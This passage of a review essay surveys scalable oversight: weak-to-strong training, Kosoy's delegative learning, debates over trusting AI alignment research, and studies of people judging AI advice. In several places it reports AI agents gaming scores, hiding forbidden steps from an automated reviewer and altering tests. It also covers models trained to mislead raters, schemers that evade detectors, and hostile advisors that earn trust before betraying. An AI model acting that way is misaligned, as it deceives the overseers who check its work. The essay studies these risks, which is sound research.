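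Another approach relates the student's gain to its misfit, which is how far its answers differ from the teacher's. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) gives the usual result:

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

If the teacher's error is 0.30, the misfit (the student's disagreement with the teacher) is 0.12 and ε is 0.02, the student's error is at most 0.30 − 0.12 + 0.02 = 0.20. Disagreement helps only to the extent that ε is small. If ε is 0.12, the formula guarantees no improvement, and the student may have replaced the teacher's mistakes with its own. The paper points out that such formulas do little to explain when the effect will occur or why it usually requires a larger student.

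The student and supervisor may also be right about different things. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) considers a model that is right 60% of the time, learns from a supervisor that is right 70% of the time, and ends up at 75%. This is less puzzling if each could answer questions that the other couldn't. A supervisor's accuracy is therefore a poor guide to its usefulness, which *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026) proves for simple mathematical models of a student. A supervisor that is 75% accurate with scattered errors could produce a better student than one that is 85% accurate but always fails in the same way, because the student may learn to fail that way too.

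Several methods try to avoid training the student on wrong labels. *Trust Functions* (2026) uses the weak teacher's internal activations to predict which of its labels are correct, and trains the student only on those. On general knowledge, quantitative reasoning and strategy games, students trained this way matched and sometimes beat students trained on correct answers. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) uses the student's own answer as the label when a classifier predicts that the student knows the answer. The researchers needed other questions with known answers to train the classifier. For superhuman tasks, developers would have to hope that a classifier trained on questions people can answer also works on questions they can't.

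Wen, Qiu and colleagues reported much higher recovery in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026). Two of the researchers spent a week tuning four earlier methods on pairs of chat replies and recovered at most 23% of the gap. AI agents then spent five days searching for better methods and recovered 97%. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and code, while another worked on mathematics but failed on code. When the researchers tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's production systems, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise.

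The agents could submit as many attempts as they liked and see how much of the gap each had recovered. They never saw the correct answers, but the scores depended on those answers and guided the agents' search. No such scores would exist for a task beyond human ability. The agents also found shortcuts in the test questions. In mathematics, for instance, the most common answer to a problem was often the right one, so a system could score well without learning anything from the weak supervisor.

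### Doing without a supervisor

If the strong model already knows the answer, the supervisor might be unnecessary. In *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025) had a model label a set of examples by itself. Their method searches for labels that the model can each predict from the others, and rules out contradictions such as marking two different answers to the same sum correct. They then trained the model on those labels.

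On tests of mathematical correctness and common misconceptions, the method worked as well as training on correct answers. The researchers also tried it on a task at which language models are far better than people: guessing which of two blog posts a man had written. Human labellers were right about 60% of the time, and the method reached 80%, the same as training on correct answers.

The method failed when the researchers defined a good poem as one that mentioned the sun. The model could not infer this preference, so its labels were no better than guesses. Some supervision is therefore still necessary when the principal wants something the model would not produce unprompted.

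In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) suspected that earlier tests had been too easy, because truth was usually the most noticeable difference between the examples. When they added a character who agreed at random with one of two solutions to a mathematics problem, most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy. When the task was to judge whether politicians' statements were true, most methods instead sorted them by political leaning. The methods were also about as confident about political opinions, which have no correct answer, as about mathematics.

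Canavan and colleagues tested methods that use no labels and methods that train a model on easy questions to prepare it for hard ones, and found none of them reliable. They did not test weak-to-strong training, but they note that it relies on similar rewards for confidence. They warn that a failure could go unnoticed in use, since people use these methods when they have no answers to check against. EleutherAI likewise thinks developers would need something more reliable than ordinary human judgement to confirm that a student model had learned the right thing.

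### Delegative reinforcement learning

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposes a different role for the weaker human. The human shows a more capable AI agent which actions are safe, and the agent works out which of them are best. Kosoy calls the human the advisor, so in her scheme the advisor is the weaker party.

Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, starts from the danger of learning by trial and error. Suppose an agent has two buttons. One pays a dollar per press, and the other ends all payments for good. Kosoy uses the word "trap" for a state like this, where the agent can never make up the loss. If the agent doesn't know which button is which, no learning method can guarantee a good result. Most mathematical guarantees for learning agents avoid the problem by assuming that there are no traps or that falling into some is acceptable.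 Neither assumption suits an agent that flies a spacecraft or performs surgery.

In Kosoy's scheme, the agent can let the human choose the next action, and it then watches what happens. Kosoy assumes that the human never takes an action that leads into a trap, so if the human presses the left button, the agent learns that pressing it is safe without needing an explanation. She also assumes that in every situation the human has at least a small chance, say 1%, of taking the best action. The human may choose badly the rest of the time, provided the agent can recover from the results.

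The agent begins with a list of theories about how the world works and how the human behaves. From time to time it picks one at random, favouring the more probable ones, and follows the best plan under that theory. Before each action, it checks whether the human might take the same action under every theory it still considers possible. If not, it lets the human choose. As it learns more, it discards theories that have become too improbable. The agent can therefore take an action it has never seen the human take, as long as the human might take it under every remaining theory.

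Kosoy proves a limit on how much the agent loses compared with an agent that knew the best plan from the start. If H is roughly the number of rounds that the agent plans for, then for large H:

share of value lost ≤ C / H^(1/4)

C does not depend on H. If H rises from 10,000 to 100 million, the limit falls from C/10 to C/100. The number of consultations with the human grows only about tenfold, although there are 10,000 times as many rounds. In the long run the agent acts almost entirely alone and comes close to the best possible result, even if the human rarely acts well. If there are no traps, a human who chose completely at random would meet Kosoy's conditions, and the agent would still learn to do nearly as well as possible.

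The theorem covers only worlds with a finite number of situations and actions, and a finite list of theories that includes the true one. A list 100 times as long also makes C more than 1,000 times as large, and H would have to be about a trillion times longer to make up for it. These figures come from an upper limit, so a real agent might learn much faster.

### Where a safe human would come from

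In an online discussion of Kosoy's work, one participant asked why anyone should assume that such an advisor exists. To avoid every catastrophic action, a person would have to understand the possible consequences of every available action. People manage this fairly well in familiar surroundings, but a capable agent may change those surroundings. The participant imagined an agent handing control of a partly built nuclear reactor to a human who doesn't know how reactors work. That human could easily cause a disaster, even if they might never have caused one alone.

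Kosoy suggested that the human keep a diary of the reasoning behind each action, and that the agent continue it. A sensible human would not build a reactor without reading an explanation of how it worked, so an agent that took only actions the human might take would have to write one first. The other participant thought this was just another way of requiring the agent to be transparent. Kosoy replied that the scheme itself would make the agent transparent, without a separate technique. She had not yet worked the idea out formally, and it would work only if the human could tell a sound explanation from a misleading one.

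The human might also stop being trustworthy during the process, for example because the agent manipulates them. *Delegative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, an earlier version of the scheme, assumes that the human puts avoiding such corruption above almost everything else, and describes its assumptions about the human as unrealistically strong. In that version, the human may be uncertain about how the world works, and the agent then does about as well as possible, judged by the human's beliefs. Kosoy later extended the scheme to a human who has a small chance of causing lasting harm, partly because she expects that a safe AI will have to stop dangerous ones, which people could not do without risk. The agent can be far better than the human at choosing among safe actions, but it depends on the human to know which actions are safe.

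## The view that advice a principal cannot check should not be used

Kosoy's agent depends on a human who never makes a catastrophic choice. Sceptics doubt that people could recognise catastrophic advice on the hardest subjects, such as how to make a more capable AI system safe. They argue that a principal who can't tell good advice from bad can't train an advisor to give good advice and shouldn't act on what it says. Most of the dispute concerns alignment research, because many AI companies plan to have AI systems do much of it. Critics of the sceptics reply that people often judge work they couldn't have done themselves.

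### Yudkowsky on judges who reward the wrong answer

Eliezer Yudkowsky accepts that developers can often train a system to do something they can't do themselves, as long as they can check whether it succeeded. For example, they can reward it for writing a program that passes tests, even if they don't know how to write the program. But the system also learns to exploit any flaws in the check. If the raters can't tell good alignment arguments from bad ones, he expects the system to learn to write whatever they find convincing.

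Yudkowsky gives the example of a charitable foundation that in 2020 expected human-level AI around 2050. Suppose the foundation wanted an AI system to say honestly whether this estimate came from sound reasoning or social conformity, but could train the system only on the foundation's own writings and judgements. Whenever the foundation held an essay contest for criticism of its views, its panel gave the prize to someone who thought AI was even less dangerous than the foundation did. A system trained on the panel's choices would learn to write reassuring essays. The argument doesn't depend on the date, though readers objected that 2050 was only the middle of a wide range. Yudkowsky says his own institute would face the same problem.

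He also doubts that inspecting a plan before using it is enough. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a correct design for an air conditioner and still not understand why cold air would come out, because they wouldn't know the physics. Similarly, an advisor that knows more about the world than its principal could propose a plan whose steps all look harmless.

The principal could choose to use only plans whose effects people fully understand. Yudkowsky thinks these would be too weak to stop other developers from building a dangerous system. He also expects the first serious mistake with a powerful enough system to kill everyone, so people couldn't try its advice and learn from the failures.

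Yudkowsky thinks people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, so he doesn't claim that a trustworthy advisor is impossible. He compares today's complicated proposals to designs for perpetual motion machines, whose inventors have lost track of where the energy comes from. One critic replied that overwhelming evidence supports the laws of thermodynamics, and that no comparable law rules out safe AI. This is true, but Yudkowsky's complaint is that the proposals lack an explanation of how people would get good suggestions when they can't verify them.

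### Wentworth on clients and experts

In *Why Not Just Outsource Alignment Research To An AI?*, John Wentworth (2023) compares people who would hand alignment research to AI with the client in a comedy sketch. The client asks an expert for seven red lines, all perpendicular to one another, some in green ink and some in transparent ink, and the expert can't make her see why this is impossible. A well-meaning expert might ignore the request and draw something sensible, while a dishonest one could draw something that looks right and hide the problems. The client and the expert might also believe they understand each other when they don't.

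In Wentworth's example of how this could happen with AI, someone asks a language model whether people will be happy with the results of its plan. A colleague examines the model's internals and finds that it is only predicting the text that usually follows such a question. Their manager concludes that the model isn't trying to deceive anyone and trusts the answer, although a prediction of likely text is no evidence about the plan. Wentworth expects at least 30% of the people who want AI to solve alignment to spot this mistake, but he thinks real mistakes would be subtler.

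People normally fix mistakes once they notice them, but a client who can't see that anything is wrong won't know to fix it. Hiring someone to check the work may not help, because the client can't tell a competent checker from one who is merely confident.

Jonathan Paulson, a commenter, objected that this view would also rule out most office jobs, since they involve work the employer couldn't do. Wentworth replied that such arrangements usually succeed for other reasons. The client may be able to do the work, may only want to keep up appearances, or may be buying something standardized, such as a simple will. Patients are easily fooled by placebos, but doctors have some idea when other doctors are wrong.

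Wentworth's uncle, who works in the septic business, hired a developer to write an app to track his customers. The app was slow and full of bugs. His uncle could see this, but he couldn't afford to keep paying new developers to build the whole app until he found a good one. A principal with bad alignment advice might be worse off, because nothing would show that the advice was bad.

Wentworth does not rule out using AI for alignment research, but he advises people to first learn as much as they can about aligning systems smarter than they are. He thinks even partial knowledge would help. Better interfaces could also prevent some mistakes. He recalls an aircraft whose pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, because its lever looked just like the flap lever. Engineers fixed this by putting a small rubber wheel on the landing-gear lever. But the designer of an interface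 for alignment research would have to know which mistakes to prevent.

### Whether checking is easier than producing

In a later review, Kosoy calls Wentworth's post insufficiently charitable because understanding an idea is easier than inventing it. If it were not, she argues, someone who had solved alignment would be no better at convincing other researchers than someone with a wrong solution. Even so, she thinks people could benefit from research done by AI only if they moved one step at a time and had strong safeguards against deception, which nobody yet knows how to build.

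Byrnes similarly pointed out that if people can't recognise a good solution, they can't solve the problem by themselves either. This weakens Wentworth's argument as a reason to prefer human research, but gives no reason to trust AI research. Wentworth answered that the people who want to hand over the problem usually haven't tried to understand it in depth.

Another commenter, Simon Fischer, joked that Wentworth's claim would settle a famous question in computer science, whether every problem whose solution is easy to check is also easy to solve. Wentworth replied that computer scientists start with an exact statement of the problem, but real clients often can't say exactly what they want.

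A principal who can check the result may not need to understand the work behind it. One commenter noted that anyone could see that the Apollo 11 astronauts had landed on the Moon and come home, and that an ordinary clinical trial could show whether a new kind of vaccine worked. Louis XV of France could have offered a fortune for a smallpox vaccine, but he had no standard way to test one. Alignment lacks a comparable test because a system that behaves well while weak may behave differently once it has more power.

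Wentworth thinks that asking an AI system to design such a test wouldn't solve the problem, because the principal would still have to check the design. A client who doesn't understand lines and geometry can't judge a plan for checking drawings, and would do better to practise drawing lines.

Cryptography is a more realistic comparison. In a separate discussion, one participant argued that recognising a good cipher or a good attack is clearly easier than inventing one. Another guessed that designing AES, a widely used encryption standard, took about 10% as much effort as learning which attacks a good cipher must resist, and added that nobody can yet prove AES is secure. Both may be right, because checking a new cipher is fairly easy only after researchers have spent years learning what to check for. If alignment is similar, people would have to do much of the research themselves before they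 could easily check an AI system's proposals.

### The counting argument

Some sceptics argue from numbers that a convincing proposal is almost certainly wrong. One participant in the same discussion imagined every possible text that is 10,000 bits long. Perhaps 2¹⁰⁰⁰ of these texts are coherent English, 2²⁰⁰ are alignment proposals that look promising to a human reviewer, and 2¹⁰⁰ of those are correct. The share of promising proposals that are correct is then:

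2¹⁰⁰ / 2²⁰⁰ = 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰

A system that chose at random among promising-looking proposals would almost never find a correct one. Training it to make proposals that look more promising would not help, so something else has to steer it towards correct ones.

A longer review would rule out more of the bad proposals. The participant offered some invented figures for this, which give the following shares if the number of correct proposals stays at 2¹⁰⁰:

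| Review | Proposals that still look good | Share that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| A quick rating during training | 2³⁰⁰ | 2⁻²⁰⁰ |
| One expert for a day | 2²⁵⁰ | 2⁻¹⁵⁰ |
| One expert for a month | 2²⁰⁰ | 2⁻¹⁰⁰ |
| One expert for five years | 2¹⁵⁰ | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 1 in 10¹⁵ |

An opponent replied that the argument applies equally to human authors. Most of the convincing proposals a person could write are also wrong, yet people do write correct ones. The calculation also implies that checking is nearly useless until the checker is almost perfect, which the opponent thought was obviously false.

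The reply succeeds because neither people nor AI systems choose texts at random. The share of accepted work that is sound depends on how often the author produces sound work and how often the reviewer accepts sound and flawed work. Suppose 10 of an author's 100 proposals are sound, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound ones and 20% of the flawed ones. The reviewer then accepts 9 sound and 18 flawed proposals, so a third of the accepted work is sound. If the author learns to exploit the reviewer, and the reviewer accepts 90% of the flawed proposals, the share falls to 10%.

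A defender of the counting argument answered that people have some insight into how they reached their conclusions. They can explain their reasoning to colleagues, and faking a whole line of thought is harder for a person than faking a conclusion. An AI system may think so differently from people that inventing a human-sounding explanation would be easier for it than reasoning that way. The argument then depends on how the system was trained and how it reasons, and counting possible texts no longer adds much.

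Another participant pointed out that reviewers can also be stricter, because they don't need to recognise every good proposal and can reject some and ask for more. In the first example, if a reviewer accepted only 30% of the sound proposals and 1% of the flawed ones, about 77% of the accepted proposals would be sound. This participant doubted that people could be that reliable without help, but was fairly optimistic about people assisted by AI.

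### Clymer on handing over to human-level researchers

Josh Clymer, an AI safety researcher, thinks people can avoid checking the work of a far superior system. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, his reply to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, proposes that people first create AI researchers about as capable as human experts and make sure that these can be trusted. The AI researchers would then have much the same task of building a slightly more capable successor that can also be trusted. The successor would do the same, so no system would have to align one vastly smarter than itself. Clymer imagines 10,000 such researchers working at ten times human speed, doing 100,000 researcher-years of work each year.

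In a less demanding version, the first system only has to follow instructions reliably on research that would take an expert 12 months. Developers ask it to build a system they can trust with 24-month tasks. Many copies of the first system could work together to grade one 24-month project. They could also give the new system forecasting questions from the past and withhold the answers, which would let them grade work they could not have done themselves.

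Yudkowsky and Soares argue in their book that a human-level AI couldn't solve alignment. They think only a system that surpasses humanity's geniuses could do so, and that people shouldn't build or trust such a system before solving alignment themselves. Clymer thinks thousands of copies of an AI that can do one-year research projects might be enough. He also asks why a system trained to follow instructions on one-year projects would stop following them on similar projects. He accepts that it might if AI systems scheme by default, pretending to cooperate while pursuing other aims, but he considers it an open question whether they do.

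Commenters objected that his first step already assumes a solution to alignment. One recalled an early RLHF experiment in which a simulated hand learned to look as if it was holding a ball, because the raters couldn't see the difference. Arguments about alignment could mislead raters in the same way. The commenter also noted that Claude, Anthropic's AI model, still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. Developers can automatically check whether Claude has altered the tests, but they have no similar check for whether changing an AI system will make it more obedient in new situations.

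Clymer replied that people would have to align only the first system, which needn't be much smarter than they are or do much more work than they can evaluate. The dispute is then over whether people can check research at roughly their own level when its author might be trying to mislead them. A commenter on Wentworth's post doubted that a suitable system exists, because it would have to be clever enough to solve new scientific problems but not to deceive people.

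### Training on questions with known answers

In *Training AI to do alignment research we don't already know how to do*, Clymer addresses the objection that raters would pass on their own mistakes. He proposes that they reward an AI system for how it investigates a question, for instance for changing its view when the evidence changes and for identifying what it is unsure about. Raters would work on questions they have no strong opinions about, such as how student loan policies affect university enrolment, and avoid ones like gun control. Developers would train several systems in slightly different ways and have them debate important decisions.

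The developers could then test the systems on questions whose answers they had held back. For example, they could remove everything written after 2020 from the training data and see whether a system predicted later events or rediscovered later findings, including alignment research from 2020 to 2025. One of Wentworth's commenters suggested a similar test of whether a system given only what people knew before Claude Shannon invented information theory would arrive at something equivalent.

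Such tests can measure a system's ability to make discoveries, but the system may still be dishonest about questions with no known answer. Clymer gives the example of a system that learns a great deal about the minimum wage and then tells politicians whatever suits their ideology. A critic added that developers would have to hide a lot of knowledge from a system to stop it from noticing which work people could grade, which might make it a poor researcher.

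Clymer accepts that his method fails if a system is scheming, and he thinks detecting scheming is the main problem for people to solve. Critics asked what developers would do if they found evidence of scheming, since training the system to stop showing that evidence might only teach it to hide its intentions.

One suggestion was to keep the detector out of training and use it only to discard models. Suppose half of the candidate models scheme, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the honest ones. Discarding the flagged models would cut the share of schemers from half to about 18%, but the remaining schemers would all be ones the detector had missed. If developers kept adjusting their methods until a model passed, they could still end up selecting for models that fool the detector.

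### Carlsmith on which research people can check

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, sets a modest first goal of building AI systems that can safely do alignment research at the level of top human experts. He argues that if people could eventually solve alignment by themselves, they could also build such systems and then work much faster with their help.

He distinguishes between evaluating a piece of research and evaluating the process that produced it. People often trust a colleague's work partly because they know the colleague is trying to get it right. They may not know this about an AI system, and so may have to rely more on judging the work itself. How well they can do that depends on the kind of research.

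Some research has a score that everyone can see, such as how often a model tells users what they want to hear. Carlsmith calls this “number go up” work and considers it the easiest to check. Ordinary science is harder to check, because people must decide whether an experiment was well designed and what its results mean. But scientists can run further experiments and check the mathematics, and they have a good record of reaching agreement. Carlsmith counts much alignment research as ordinary science and is fairly optimistic about automating it.

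Conceptual research is the hardest to check, because people can only think and argue about it. Carlsmith's examples include philosophy, forecasting the long-term future and some political disputes, in which people have disagreed for a very long time. He also counts the original proposals for amplification, debate and recursive reward modelling as conceptual, since nobody could test them properly when they appeared.

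Carlsmith would automate experimental research first and use it to get better at checking conceptual work. Automated researchers could compare oversight methods, study how models behave in unfamiliar situations and develop tools for examining models' internals. He is cautiously optimistic that people can build the first expert-level AI researchers without major conceptual advances. Someone must still combine many experimental results into a judgement about whether a system is safe, which is partly conceptual work.

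*Automated alignment is harder than you think* is less optimistic about that judgement. It argues that even if no AI system sabotages the research, both people and AI systems could overlook the same systematic errors and wrongly conclude that the next system is safe. This would be worse than failing to find a solution, because developers who know they have failed can still decide not to use the system.

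### Research scored by benchmarks

In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported strong results on research with measurable goals. They gave AI agents ten problems, including deception, sycophancy and privacy violations. For each problem, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them on a small language model for up to 48 hours. Each method could use about 30 minutes of training on one graphics processor.

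The agents could see their scores on three to five benchmarks (standard tests) for each problem, but not the test questions. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap it closed between the model's starting score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions using a geometric mean (multiplying n fractions and taking the nth root), so a method that closed 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third scored zero overall, although its ordinary average would have been 60%. They also rejected methods that clearly reduced the model's general abilities.

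For every problem, the agents' top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods chosen for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and, in almost all cases, in simulated conversations designed to provoke bad behaviour. But when the agents had only one benchmark to improve, their gains did not carry over to other tests.

To compare the agents with human researchers, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, who could each spend up to eight hours on a proposal. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven problems with human submissions. Anthropic, which supported the work, reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, while the human researchers closed 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result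 was the best of about 150 attempts. Some of the agents' lead could be luck, because the best of many noisy scores tends to be too high.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 2.4% of 1,601 recorded runs. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method in the hope of a luckier score. Others made training data that imitated a benchmark, or hid a forbidden step from the automatic reviewer. The researchers excluded these runs, but the 2.4% does not count any cheating they missed. The reviewer that approved the code also used Claude Opus 4.8, so it may have shared the agents' blind spots.

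The study is good evidence that people can use AI research when they have several sound tests and keep some hidden. It doesn't test whether people can judge a new theory of alignment. Chen and colleagues chose these problems partly because success didn't depend on open-ended human judgement.

### Research judged by experts

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents a less clearly defined task. They asked the agents to answer the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of credit for the model and extra computing power for experiments. The original authors then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions.

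Both authors' reviews were clear rejections, with overall scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had done all the engineering without human help, but they tested their ideas on small or artificial datasets and drew conclusions that the evidence did not support. They abandoned their most ambitious goals within ten hours and finished with more than half their model budget unspent. When the researchers repeated one task with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, they saw nearly all the same problems.

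The agents also asked AI reviewers for comments on their drafts. Over dozens of rounds, the agents' review process never recommended acceptance, and the AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults that the human authors later found. The agents responded mainly by adding caveats. In this case, spotting the faults was easier for AI systems than correcting them, which supports the view that checking work is easier than producing it.

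But the human reviewers had spent months on the same questions, so they met Wentworth's condition that a client should be able to do the work. Their success does not show that less expert people could judge it. The papers were also plainly weak, so the study did not test whether experts would notice a subtle error in a convincing paper. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers knew an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach.

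Ordinary reviewers are much less reliable. Kirgis and colleagues describe two experiments in which NeurIPS had separate committees review the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if reviewed again. If a developer submitted enough AI-written papers, some would probably get in by luck.

AI systems that can do the engineering but not the rest could still help human researchers. One of Clymer's commenters guessed that systems able to complete week-long machine-learning tasks could make safety research five to ten times faster, even without interesting ideas of their own. A critic doubted that enough of the work consists of such tasks. Even if AI did its share instantly, the speed-up could be at most:

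1 / (1 − share of the work that AI does)

AI would have to do 80% of the work for research to go five times faster, and 90% for it to go ten times faster. People would still decide what to study and what the results mean, so they would not have to trust advice they couldn't check.

### Proofs checked by computer

OpenAI's mathematical release of October 2026 shows how much people can safely accept from a system that outperforms them if a computer can check its work. A mathematician doesn't have to trust the author, find the proof convincing or understand all of it. Wyeth's proof-only advisor relies on the same kind of check.

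About 400 of the manuscripts came without Lean code, so people have to check them in other ways. A complete formal proof of the right statement would have exposed the sign error behind the three retractions, but a paper can include Lean code without such a proof of its main result.

People still have to check what the code proves, as specialists did with the Yang–Mills and Navier–Stokes results. The specialists could compare the code with careful definitions of the problems that mathematicians and physicists had already worked out. There is no agreed formal definition of an aligned AI system, so a principal could have a valid proof about a system and still be unsure whether it was safe.

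## What a single stronger advisor does to a weaker principal's judgement

Most advice can't be checked by computer, so its effect depends on how well the principal judges it. A stronger advisor has more to teach, but its mistakes and tricks are harder to spot. Which effect is larger depends on whether the advisor is honest but sometimes wrong, has learned to win approval, or acts to make the principal fail. The evidence is strongest for honest advisors and weakest for hostile ones.

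### Honest advisors that make mistakes

In an encouraging early study from 2022, Bowman and colleagues found that people who could question an unreliable chat assistant did better than both the assistant alone and people working alone. On exam questions, participants learned to rely on its facts but not on its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. They also checked whether it contradicted itself by asking about each possible answer in a new conversation. On timed questions about stories, they asked it for quotations and looked these up in the text.

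However, the participants saw the correct answer after each question, which real overseers would not. They also became overconfident. When the group's combined answer to an exam question had 99% confidence, the highest possible, it was right only 81% of the time.

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, got less encouraging results with questions on law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. They chose these subjects so that participants would rarely know anything the AI model didn't, and told participants that the model was usually but not always right. In their first study, 192 people each answered four two-option questions, chatted with the model, and answered again.

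| Experiment | People alone | Advisor alone | People with advisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022, exam questions | 57% | 66% | 75% |
| 2022, timed stories | 49% | 67% | 77% |
| 2025, chat | 55% | 75% | 71% |
| 2025, online research | 73% | 75% | 73–74% |

The people in the 2025 chat study learned a lot from the model, but they would have done better still by always accepting its first answer. The model was wrong on exactly one of each person's four questions, or 192 times in all. People corrected 72 of these mistakes, about 38%. But their overall score implies that they kept only about 82% of the model's right answers. If p is the advisor's accuracy, k the share of its right answers that people keep and r the share of its wrong answers that they correct, then:

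accuracy with advisor = p × k + (1 − p) × r

Here that is 0.75 × 0.82 + 0.25 × 0.38, or about 71%. By the same formula, an honest advisor gets harder to improve on as it gets better. Suppose a person wrongly rejects 5% of the advisor's right answers. If the advisor is right 75% of the time, the person must correct more than 15% of its mistakes to be more accurate than the advisor alone. If it is right 95% of the time, they must correct more than 95% of them. The person makes better decisions with the stronger advisor, but their checking contributes less.

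In 40 of the 72 cases where people corrected a mistake, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. In another 20, the model gave the right answer when they asked again. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions wouldn't work against a skilled deceiver, or against a model whose false beliefs are consistent with each other.

### Why more research can make things worse

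In their second study, Recchia and colleagues gave people more time and let them use outside sources. They paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers read an answer by GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching it online. Half of them also received GPT-4's suggestions about what to look up, but these didn't help. Experts judged that only about 40% of the suggestions would lead a non-expert in a useful direction.

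After their research, the freelancers were more confident in GPT-4's answer, even when it was wrong. Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports what one already believes. Someone who expects an answer to be right may count every true detail in it as support, although the details can all be true and the conclusion false. The effect persisted among freelancers who were offered a $15 bonus for each correct answer. Still, the research had some value, because the freelancers' confidence rose less when GPT-4 was wrong than when it was right.

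Ten other people answered the same questions using online research but no AI. They scored 73% on average, about the same as those who had seen GPT-4's answers. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 freelancers, while another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to show whether reading the AI's answer first lowered the best researchers' scores.

Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed the 2022 data. On the exam questions, assisted participants were less likely to be right when they had exchanged more than one message with the assistant. Perhaps participants did well by giving their own answer when they knew it and otherwise accepting the assistant's. A person can do this without being able to judge an argument, and it helps less as models' knowledge comes to include everything the person knows. But harder questions may have led to longer conversations, so the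 pattern doesn't prove that questioning the assistant was useless. The pattern also doesn't explain the gains on the timed stories.

A wider review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which Recchia and colleagues summarise, covered 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023. On average, people working with an AI system did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. The combination usually beat both when the people were better than the AI (a negative capability gap), but usually did worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (a positive gap).

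One possible remedy is for the principal to form a view before seeing the advice. Bowman and colleagues cite earlier work in which teams did worse when the AI gave its answer first. But forming an independent view is difficult if the principal can guess what the advisor will say. Someone assessing whether a highly capable AI system is aligned may expect it to claim that it is, and may already be inclined to believe it.

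### Advisors trained to win approval

An advisor trained with RLHF can learn to mislead people without any intention to deceive them. In 2024, Jiaxin Wen and colleagues tested this by training language models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then giving people between 3 and 10 minutes to judge whether the results were correct. The training made the models more convincing but no more accurate. The share of wrong results that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the passages and 18 for the programs. Some faulty programs passed the tests people had written to check them.

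The time limit probably made people easier to mislead, but raters are often in a hurry too. A developer who looked only at the ratings would have thought the models were improving, so using approval to measure progress can be misleading.

Other work suggests that an advisor's effect on the principal's judgement depends heavily on what its training rewards. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* describes research in which developers trained a model to write solutions that a weaker model could check, which also made the solutions easier for hurried people to check. It also describes an experiment in which explanations from language models helped people check facts faster but led them to accept convincing wrong answers. Explanations therefore protect the principal only if they make errors easier to find.

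A stronger advisor can do more damage when it argues for whatever answer it is given. In earlier consultancy experiments that Recchia and colleagues describe, judges agreed more often with stronger advisors and so made more mistakes.

### Chess and the hostile advisor

Studying an advisor that wants the principal to fail requires a task with a clear result and a known gap in skill, and chess has both. Ratings measure each player's strength, and chess programs have long been far better than any person. In *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2020) proposed giving a player an AI advisor that wants the player either to win or to lose. They call the advisor an oracle because it can affect the game only by sending messages.

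The player doesn't know which kind of oracle they have, but knows how likely each kind is. Hostile oracles are common enough that ignoring all advice would be better than following all of it. The experiment would test whether the player can do better still by choosing which advice to follow. Miller and colleagues would first train AI systems to play every part and later put people in the player's place. The player would choose a move before hearing the advice, and could then keep it or switch to one the oracle recommended. This would show how much the advice influenced them.

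The experimenters would then vary the odds that the oracle is friendly to find the point at which the player stops listening. If the player ignored the oracle whenever those odds were below 40%, that would be worse news for AI safety than a threshold of 20%. They could also vary the skill gap, the length of the messages and whether the player can ask questions. They would learn little from games in which the player is already losing badly, because someone with nothing to lose might follow any advice.

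A hostile oracle can't recommend obviously bad moves, because the player would stop listening. It has to find moves that look good to that player and fail several turns later, which requires understanding how people see the board. A friendly oracle is constrained too, because the best move may look absurd to a weaker player, and the oracle may have to recommend a worse move that the player can understand.

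Miller and colleagues use a simpler game to show when good advice proves that an oracle is friendly. The player opens two of many doors, and the oracle suggests one before each choice. One door hides a great prize, another hides a small prize, and the rest hide nothing. If the player finds the great prize behind the first door suggested, they can trust the second suggestion, because a hostile oracle wouldn't have led them to the great prize just to keep them from the small one.

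Now suppose that one of the doors hides a trap, which does far more harm than the great prize does good but works only if the player opens it second. A hostile oracle can now afford to give away the great prize to win the player's trust. If the small prize is worth 10 dollars and the trap costs 1,000, a player who is 90% sure that the oracle is friendly should expect the second suggestion to be worth:

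0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 1,000 = −91 dollars

The player would have to be more than 99% sure to break even. A good record is therefore weak evidence that an advisor is trustworthy if the advisor can expect to gain much more by betraying the principal later. A principal facing a much stronger advisor may not know that an opportunity for betrayal exists.

### The deception chess games of 2023

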